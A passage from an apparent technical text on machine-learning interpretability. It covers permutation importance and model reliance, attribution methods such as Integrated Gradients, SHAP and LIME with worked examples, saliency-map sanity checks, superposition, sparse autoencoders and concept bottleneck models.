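We can still find out how a particular model uses a predictor. The model 11x₁ − 9x₂ relies on x₁ with a weight of 11 and on x₂ with a weight of −9, and anyone who can run the model can discover this. Fisher and colleagues use the word "reliance" to distinguish a model's use of a predictor from the predictor's importance in the world. We cannot tell whether x₁ matters more than x₂ for the task from data in which the two are always equal. More data would help only if it included rows in which the sensors differ.

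An engineer can also choose among the four models by adding a criterion. A preference for small weights, which many training procedures include, selects x₁ + x₂ and halves the effect of a dead sensor. But the weights are then equal because of the engineer's preference, not because of anything discovered about the sensors.

Confusing these two kinds of importance can lead people to overrate some predictors and underrate others. If the time of a blood test has a high importance score in the kidney network, a doctor might conclude that timing is medically important, even though another network does as well without it. If both sensors have a conditional importance of 0, an engineer might conclude that losing one would be harmless, but it would be disastrous if the product uses 11x₁ − 9x₂.

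Whether Hooker and Mentch's objection to shuffling applies also depends on the purpose. A model will never be given a row describing a pregnant man, so its behaviour on such a row is irrelevant. But a broken sensor produces rows that do not occur in normal data, and the engineer needs to know what the model does with them. Shuffling x₂ roughly simulates this fault. If x₂ is stuck at 0, the mean squared error of the four models rises by 0, 4, 1 and 81. These increases are half the scores in the table because a stuck reading adds no variation of its own. An engineer who knows how a sensor is likely to fail would do better to simulate that fault directly.

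### Finding reliance that should not exist

Importance scores are at their most useful when the engineer already knows that a predictor should have no influence. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a result for this, about a score that uses changes in the output instead of changes in the loss:

½ · average of [ f(row with xⱼ shuffled) − f(original row) ]²

If the shuffle is unrestricted, this score is 0 if and only if the model does not depend on xⱼ. A clearly positive score for a photograph's date would therefore be good evidence that a pedestrian detector uses the date. This holds even if other equally accurate detectors ignore it, since the question is about this one. The loss is less reliable because shuffling can change many outputs without changing the average loss. An estimate of 0 from a limited number of shuffles also does not prove that the network ignores the predictor, because the network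 may use it only in rare situations.

A model can also use a predictor's information when that predictor's score is 0. The model 2x₂ has a score of 0 for x₁, even though x₂ carries exactly the same information. If x₁ recorded a person's race and x₂ something closely tied to it, such as their address, the score would wrongly suggest that the model does not use information about race. Shuffling the predictor together with its suspected substitutes is a better test, but it works only for substitutes that someone has thought of and recorded.

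The range of a predictor's importance across good models can help even when the model being studied is secret. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using public criminal records from Broward County in Florida. They could not examine COMPAS itself, so they calculated how much any model in a large class that predicted its scores fairly well could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible substitutes for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

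If engineers find that a network relies on a predictor it should not use, they can remove the predictor and retrain. Accuracy need not fall if the original model used the predictor only by chance, as with the timestamps in the kidney networks. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink may have reflected information that was not otherwise visible in the photograph, in which case a network that ignored it could not have achieved the best possible test score. That network would still be better for new patients, whose skin no doctor has marked yet.

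## What attribution methods calculate and what they can show

Feature importance describes a whole dataset, but an engineer often needs to explain a single output. For example, the engineer may want to know which pixels led a detector to report a pedestrian in a particular photograph. An attribution method gives each predictor, in this case each pixel, a number for that output. For photographs, software usually displays the numbers as a saliency map, a picture in which the pixels with large attributions stand out. The many attribution methods can rank the same pixels very differently, partly because they calculate different things.

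### Four ways to calculate an attribution

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ. It measures how fast the output f changes when predictor xᵢ rises slightly and the other predictors stay fixed. Software calculates it for all predictors at once by working backwards through the layers, much as it calculates gradients for the weights during training.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one predictor:

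f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

If a network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, its gradient at x = 2 is 0. This suggests that x doesn't matter, although changing x from 2 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The engineer first chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the network responds to. For photographs they suggest a black image. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, calculates the gradient at many points on the way, and multiplies each predictor's average gradient by the distance that the predictor has moved:

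IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and x moves by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well enough.

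Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The software starts from the baseline, switches the predictors to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so a predictor's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the output when the predictors in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With n predictors,

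φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the predictors in S come before i. Shapley values are also complete, but they take far more work. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels there are 10,000! orders, so programs such as the widely used SHAP estimate the values from samples, or treat patches of the image as single predictors.

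LIME replaces the network with a simpler model near the input. It makes random variations of the input, runs the network on each and finds the weighted sum of predictors that best imitates the outputs. In the version used by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the weights w and a constant b minimise

average of [ f(z) − b − w · z ]² + λ|w|²

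over random inputs z close to x. The second term keeps the weights small. The weights are the attributions, and they need not add up to anything.

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this predictor changes very slightly? |
| Integrated Gradients | How does the difference from the baseline divide up if all predictors move together in a straight line? |
| Shapley values | How does the difference from the baseline divide up if predictors switch one at a time, averaged over all orders? |
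| LIME | How much weight does this predictor have in the weighted sum that best imitates the network near this input? |

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose a car raises an alarm only when its camera and its radar both detect an obstacle. Each reading is 1 if the sensor detects one and 0 if not, and the output is f = x₁ · x₂. Both readings are now 1, so the output is 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
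|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, with λ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both readings equal α. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α and averages 1/2 over the path. For the Shapley values, switching one reading to its actual value leaves the output at 0, and then switching the other raises it to 1. Each reading is switched second in half of the orders, so each again gets 1/2. If the baseline is (1, 0), x₁ already has its actual value, so both methods give it 0 and give x₂ the whole difference.

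With the baseline (0, 0), the engineer compares the alarm with an empty road, whereas with (1, 0) the engineer compares it with the moment when only the camera had registered something, and the radar then made the difference. Both answers are correct, but a report that "the radar has an attribution of 1" is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

A baseline can also hide input features that the model relies on. Integrated Gradients assigns an attribution of exactly 0 to any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a pedestrian's black coat gets an attribution of 0, however much the detector depends on the coat's shape.

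Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. For example, min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 until both variables have been switched to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

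Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued for Integrated Gradients by listing properties that an attribution should have, such as completeness and equal credit for interchangeable inputs. They claimed that among methods that follow a single path, only theirs has them all. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have found counterexamples. To repair the claim, they proved that for each of four other lists of properties, Integrated Gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies the list. An engineer who wants the properties on one of these lists can use such a proof to identify the method, but must still choose a baseline.

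### Averages in place of a single baseline

SHAP usually averages over the dataset instead of using a single baseline. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the predictors in S keep their actual values and the others are drawn from the dataset. Marginal Shapley values draw the other predictors from random rows, regardless of the values in S, while conditional Shapley values draw them only from rows that match those values.

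The two sensors whose readings are always equal, with mean 0, show the difference. For an input of (1, 1), two of the faultless models discussed earlier have these Shapley values:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 11x₁ − 9x₂ | 11 and −9 | 1 and 1 |

As with permutation importance, the marginal values show how each model uses its sensors but rely on impossible rows, while the conditional values can't distinguish the models. The conditional values also give half the credit to the second sensor in a model that never uses it, because x₂ is as informative as x₁. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers showing that conditional values can give large attributions to predictors with no influence on the model.

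Marginal values therefore suit questions about the network itself, while conditional values suit questions about which readings are informative. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of collinear predictors can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so no method can avoid the conflict entirely.

### Credit for a predictor that could not have mattered

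Averaging over other inputs has a stranger effect, which needs no correlation at all. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider a classifier with three predictors that are each 0 or 1:

output = (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)

The output is x₂ if the predictor x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 are enough to guarantee the output of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva call a predictor relevant if it belongs to at least one set that guarantees the output and from which no predictor can be removed without losing that guarantee. Here the only such set is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant.

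If all eight inputs are equally likely, the average output is 1/2. The Shapley values divide up the difference of −1/2 between the actual output and this average. They are −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and +1/8 for x₃. The irrelevant predictor, x₃, gets credit because many of the comparisons do not fix the value of the switch, x₁, and in those cases learning that x₃ is 1 raises the expected output.

This example is mild because x₃ still has the smallest value of the three. In a decision tree described in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the irrelevant predictor has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant predictors can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes-or-no variables.

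*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a later paper in the same series, addresses the objection that relevance and attribution are different measures, so a mismatch between them refutes neither. It argues that a predictor can be crucial to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of 0, and that it is hard to give such a value a meaning that would not mislead people.

The reply seems right about the mathematics, since 1/8 is the correct value for x₃ in a comparison with the average of all inputs. The answer to it also seems right about the danger, because that value would mislead an engineer who asked whether x₃ could have changed this output. A different baseline removes the problem here. If the baseline is the single input (1, 1, 0), which has the switch in the same position, x₂ gets −1 and x₃ gets 0.

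### A limit on what attributions can predict

People often read attributions as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion for patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The product x₁ · x₂ shows that a zero attribution does not imply no effect. If the readings can be negative and the baseline is (−1, −1), the output is 1 for both the baseline and the input (1, 1), so there is no difference to divide up, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign 0 to each reading. Yet setting either reading to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

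Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general theorem about such inferences. A user wants to know how the output behaves when one predictor changes by at most δ and the others stay fixed, for instance whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the attributions for one input and has to decide between the two possibilities. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete.
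- It is also linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each predictor, then each predictor's attribution is what its own function would give it alone.
- The class of possible models is rich. It contains models with either behaviour near the input that continue in straight pieces elsewhere in any way we like. Networks of rectifiers can do this if they are not too small.
- The baseline, or some of the data used in its place, lies outside the range in which the user wants to vary the predictor.

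Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two conditions. Let p be the lowest probability that the user's rule is right for any rising model, and q the lowest for any falling model. The theorem is that p + q ≤ 1. The rule is "no better than random guessing" in the sense that rules that ignore the model already achieve p + q = 1. For example, tossing a coin gives p = q = 1/2, and always answering "rising" gives p = 1 and q = 0.

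The proof needs only two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour. In the simplest case, there is a single predictor with input 1, baseline 0 and δ = 0.1. The first model is f(x) = x, which rises everywhere. The second rises as 11x/9 until x = 0.9, then falls as 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. If the user answers "rising" with probability h on seeing an attribution of 1, the answer is right with probability h for the first model and 1 − h for the second, and these add up to 1. For networks with more predictors, we can use models that depend on only one of them, and linearity keeps its attribution the same.

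Conversely, two models can behave identically near the input but have different attributions because they differ at the baseline. The plain gradient does not have this weakness. In the original construction, it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, it always shows whether a model is sensitive to a predictor.

The theorem doesn't show how often the worst case arises, and training may rarely produce models like the second one, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They used five tabular and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each with different random seeds, and calculated attributions for 20 test inputs per network. They then varied one predictor at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to check whether the attributions had indicated which direction would raise the output and whether the output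 was unusually sensitive to that predictor.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods were close to random guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods than the tabular results. The image experiments varied single pixels, whereas people who read saliency maps usually look at whole regions. In the tabular data, each predictor is something a person might ask about.

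Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a narrower question and a direct test. To find out whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray, an engineer can vary the watermark's pixels at random and see whether the output changes. If it never changes for a network that ignores the watermark, the test raises no false alarms. The chance of missing a real response shrinks with every run, provided that the engineer knows a limit L on how fast the output can change relative to the pixels. For one pixel and n runs, the chance of detecting a response of size ε within a range δ is

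1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a response of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs give 92 percent. For ten pixels together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90 percent, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A direct test is therefore practical for a small patch that someone already suspects, but not for searching a whole photograph.

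### Whether the maps depend on the weights

A more basic doubt is whether some saliency maps describe the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the saliency map after each step with the original. They tested Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 steps, along with small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. If a map hardly changes when the network loses everything it has learned, it can't help anyone find faults in what the network learned.

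Gradient maps changed substantially when layers were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each rectifier during the backward pass, did not change however many layers were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses neither a network nor training data. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95 percent of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

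The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure of similarity. The bird in one photograph remained visible in the maps after several steps of randomization. The ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their attributions also stayed similar, but when the ranking took signs into account, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

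Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). In their reply, *A Note about* (2018), they traced the apparent insensitivity to the missing signs of the attributions and to the black baseline. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black and get 0 for any network, which makes any two maps look alike. When they left out the black pixels on 50 such images, the correlation fell to about 0.4, even without signs. Multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers gives a similar correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image itself. They did not claim to show that attributions are trustworthy. The fuller study by Adebayo and colleagues reports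 correlations both with and without signs, and its warning about judging maps by eye still holds.

The case against guided backpropagation has also weakened. An image of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network may produce a map that highlights it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) uses tasks designed so that the right map is known and a random network is unlikely to produce it. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a certain list determined the label. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso when the network was trained, but highlighted both halves when it was random. The paper gives examples and no error rate, so it is evidence that guided backpropagation can work but doesn't show how often it does.

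Passing the randomisation test also means less than it seems to. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that maps of pure random noise get excellent scores because they differ completely each time. A good map should keep some features when only the upper layers are random, because if the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can, and its attribution should stay at 0. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation predicted the effects much better than gradients or Integrated Gradients did. The test can therefore expose a map that has nothing to do with the weights, but it is a poor way to rank the others.

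### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in American companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried when the methods picked different top predictors, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed. One described a rejected loan for which a past bankruptcy counted towards the rejection according to one method and against it according to another.

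Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including the four above, on models for four datasets:

- They trained a network to reproduce the COMPAS risk scores of defendants from seven predictors. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the predictors were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.
- On news articles, they compared the 11 most important words. Most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10 percent of these words in the same position.
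- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

Some of this disagreement can arise without an error in any method. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, with input (1, 10) and baseline (0, 0), the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so it ranks x₁ first. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by each input's distance from the baseline, which gives 3 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so it ranks x₂ first. Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this explanation. Gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with the product of gradient and input, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. An engineer can resolve such a conflict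 by deciding whether to measure the effect of small changes in the input or the effect of its difference from a baseline.

Few people seem to do this. Krishna and colleagues also showed users conflicting attributions and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of the responses, users followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When SHAP was one of the two conflicting methods, users chose it about two thirds of the time.

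*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different attribution methods agree about them, with the engineer controlling the amount of agreement. This may produce networks that are easier to describe, but it does not make agreement a test of correctness. Two methods that use the same black baseline will both assign no influence to a black coat, even if the network relies on it.

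The basic position has not changed much since. In their July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey trace sensitivity to the baseline, failed randomisation tests and disagreement between methods to the assumptions built into each method. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, and conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to its method's assumptions. The checklist would have shortened many of the disputes above, but an engineer can't use it to decide which assumptions suit a given purpose.

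### What the methods do well

Attributions are exact when the question is about a difference from a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where people use the output as a number and may want all of it accounted for. An engineer can also choose a baseline to match the question. For a pedestrian detector, this could be a photograph of the same street just before the pedestrian stepped into view. The attributions then divide the change in the detector's score among the pixels that differ, and unchanged pixels get 0 because they did not contribute.

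The impossibility theorem applies only if the baseline lies outside the range that the user cares about, so a well-chosen baseline can avoid it. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the rising and falling models from the proof have attributions of 0.1 and −0.1. But each attribution is then only the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, which the user could find by running the model twice.

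Saliency maps can also help find shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data, such as the surgical ink around skin lesions. The maps of espressos and baboons show that a map can pick out the object that decides a label when the task makes clear which object that is. If a map highlights the ink, there is good reason to suspect that the network relies on it. However, a network can depend strongly on a feature whose attribution is 0, so the absence of a highlight is only weak evidence that the network ignores the ink.

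Attributions are therefore most useful for proposing tests. In one photograph examined by Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlighted a cabbage butterfly and parts of the leaf it was sitting on. The map does not show whether the network would still recognise the butterfly elsewhere, but it suggests changing the background. An engineer can put the butterfly on a stone and run the network again, then do the same with many other photographs. The new pictures have to look natural because, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn, a score can also drop when the altered image is unlike the network's training images. If the network keeps failing on butterflies in realistic photographs without leaves, the engineer has found a fault in the property itself, whatever the attribution method calculated.

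## Why single neurons rarely match single properties

Attribution methods can divide an output among neurons as well as pixels. But engineers know what a pixel measures and usually don't know what a neuron represents. If each neuron in a pedestrian detector responded to one recognisable thing, such as a leg or a bicycle wheel, engineers could label the neurons and trace requirements to the labels.

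Some neurons come close to matching a single property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, clearly detect one thing, such as a curve. They add that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. A well-known example, also in InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

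### Patterns across several neurons

In a distributed representation, each feature corresponds to a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. For example, with two neurons, feature A might add (0.71, 0.71) to their activations and feature B might add (0.71, −0.71). We can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the products. When both features are present, the activations are (1.41, 0), and this method correctly gives a strength of 1 for each feature.

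The network has lost no information, but neither neuron has a sensible label. The first responds equally to A and B. The second is at 0 when both features are present or when neither is.

In some parts of a network, single neurons have no special status. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Someone could mix the numbers in every list by the same reversible rule and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights. The model's outputs would stay the same, although every position in the list would now mean something else. This doesn't generally work where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Training is therefore somewhat more likely to line up internal features with single neurons there, but it often doesn't.

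Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has more neurons than internal features. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), mathematical work has shown that random starting weights can cause this, because some features happen to start out on the same neuron.

### More internal features than neurons

A network can also store more internal features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Take three features and two neurons, with the features' directions at 120 degrees to each other:

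feature 1: (1, 0)
feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are again the sum of the directions of the features present, but in this example they can be negative. The first neuron responds to all three features, with an activation of 1 for the first and −0.5 for each of the others.

| Features present | Activations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
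| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rectifier in the next layer removes the negative readings, so the network reads any feature correctly when it appears alone. When features 1 and 2 are both present, it reads 0.5 for feature 1 instead of 1. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the network reads 0 for each, as if none were present.

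Whether superposition reduces the error depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present in one input out of 100, independently of the others. The squared errors of the three rectified readings then add up to about 0.00015 on average. If the network instead gave features 1 and 2 a neuron each and always read feature 3 as 0, the average error would be 0.01, about 66 times as large. But if each feature is present in half of the inputs, superposition has a larger average error (0.56) than leaving out feature 3 (0.5).

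Researchers had speculated about superposition before, but Elhage and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it clearly in trained networks. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features x through fewer neurons and then restore it:

x̂ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

loss = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here Wx is the list of activations in the narrow layer, Wᵀ is the weight table W with its rows and columns swapped, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. One experiment used five features of different importance and two neurons. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of the inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

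A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for many more overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues also found that a small network can calculate absolute values while its features are in superposition, so features can overlap during computation as well as in storage. They warned that it was "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks.

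Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few of a language model's neurons. When they limited the probes to one neuron, they found individual neurons that were highly relevant to a particular feature. According to the summary of their results in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, the early layers appear to hold many features in superposition, while the middle layers contain some dedicated neurons. Like other probe results, these are stronger evidence of what the neurons carry than of what they do.

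Rare features are the most worrying ones for safety requirements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. However, training optimizes only the loss. People in wheelchairs may appear in very few training images and still be essential to the requirement. Unless the engineers weight those images more heavily in the loss, training is unlikely to produce a neuron dedicated to people in wheelchairs.

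### Taking the activations apart after training

If the features are directions, researchers can look for the directions and ignore the neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is its dictionary, and its own units are called latents, one for each direction. For activations x, a sparse autoencoder calculates

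z = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

and training minimises

average of [ |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ]

The columns of W_d are the directions, each fixed at length 1. The first term of the loss penalises reconstructing the activations poorly, and the second penalises using many latents at once. The analyst chooses the size of the dictionary and the weight λ. In an early experiment, Anthropic used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions for a single layer of 512 neurons. Later dictionaries have millions of latents, too many for people to examine one by one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to write and test a description of each latent.

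The loss does not depend on meaning or on what the network does with the activations, so the description with the lowest loss is not always the right one. In the example with three features, features 1 and 2 together produce (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary containing the three true directions needs two latents to reconstruct this, each at 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, a single latent pointing at (0.5, 0.87) gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours a latent for the combination, although the network has no fourth feature.

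A larger dictionary also tends to split one general feature into several specific ones. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes dictionary size as a "knob" for resolution. A small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large one shows more detail. This is convenient for exploring a network but makes tracing a requirement harder. A small dictionary might have one latent for pedestrians, while a larger one might have separate latents for children, cyclists pushing their bicycles and people seen from behind. The requirement would then link to one latent or several depending on the dictionary's size, which is not a property of the detector.

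Splitting can also leave exceptions in the general feature, which is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes it in latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. One of these responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a latent for that word activated instead. Absorption happens because it reduces the penalty. Suppose the word "short" adds two directions at right angles, one for "begins with S" and one for its meaning. The penalty is 2λ with a separate latent for each direction, but only about 1.4λ with a single latent that points halfway between them and has an activation of about 1.4. An exception for wheelchairs would matter more than one for the word "short", and an engineer who checked the general latent on ordinary examples could easily miss it.

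The dictionary also depends on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. With 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, Meta's language model, only about 30 percent of the features were shared between seeds. The language model was the same each time, so this disagreement has a different source from the disagreement between networks trained with different seeds. Autoencoders with the penalty given above were more stable than a newer kind. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations instead of a complete list of the features the model uses.

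Even a stable latent may have a misleading label. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's guide to the field, mentions that a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Good scores for a whole dictionary offer little reassurance, because sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score about as well on the usual measures.

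In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intentions in users' messages, including kinds of message that the detector had not seen in training. A simple probe on the model's activations detected them almost perfectly. Probes on the latents of a sparse autoencoder did worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of message, and the team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test is good evidence that the latents leave out or scatter useful information. It is weaker evidence about whether they describe what the model computes, because it measured only what probes could read.

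Researchers have since dealt with some of the faults in the original design. For example, the penalty makes latents activate too weakly. If the correct activation is 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. One remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input, but Paulo and Belrose found this newer kind less stable.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduce absorption but make reconstruction slightly worse. They use a series of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activations without the larger ones. If a specialised latent for "short" exists only in a larger dictionary, the general latent in a smaller one still has to fire on "short".

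Another design from 2025, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, restricts the directions to mixtures of activations from real data, which makes the dictionaries for image networks much more consistent between seeds. But this restriction selects one answer among several, as the preference for small weights did in the example of the two sensors, so agreement between runs does not prove that the network uses those directions.

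### Assigning roles during training

Engineers can avoid searching for features afterwards by deciding in advance what some of the neurons should mean. A concept bottleneck model, proposed by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), does this in two stages. The first network, g, predicts a list of concepts from the input, and a second one, f, has to calculate the output from that list alone:

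concepts ĉ = g(x)

output ŷ = f(ĉ)

loss = error in ŷ + λ · error in ĉ

In a model that recognises birds, for instance, the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape. If the model labels a wing black and a person can see that it is brown, the person can correct the concept and have f recalculate the output. In a pedestrian detector, engineers could reserve neurons for "person on foot" and "person in a wheelchair", so that each property could be traced to specific neurons.

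A bottleneck model can be nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, the best one identified about 80 percent of the birds correctly, compared with about 82 percent for a standard network, and on knee X-rays the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy. But the engineers have to choose the concepts and label the training images with them. The network g is also still an ordinary network, so the trace stops at the concept neurons, without showing how the pixels lead to them.

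Labeled neurons have a subtler problem, which researchers call information leakage. A concept neuron usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and training can encode extra information in the exact value. Suppose a model gives "person on foot" a score of 0.95 for adults and 0.91 for children. Both scores count as yes, and with the usual logarithmic loss the lower one adds only about 0.04 to the error. But f can use this difference to distinguish children from adults, even though the list contains no concept for age.

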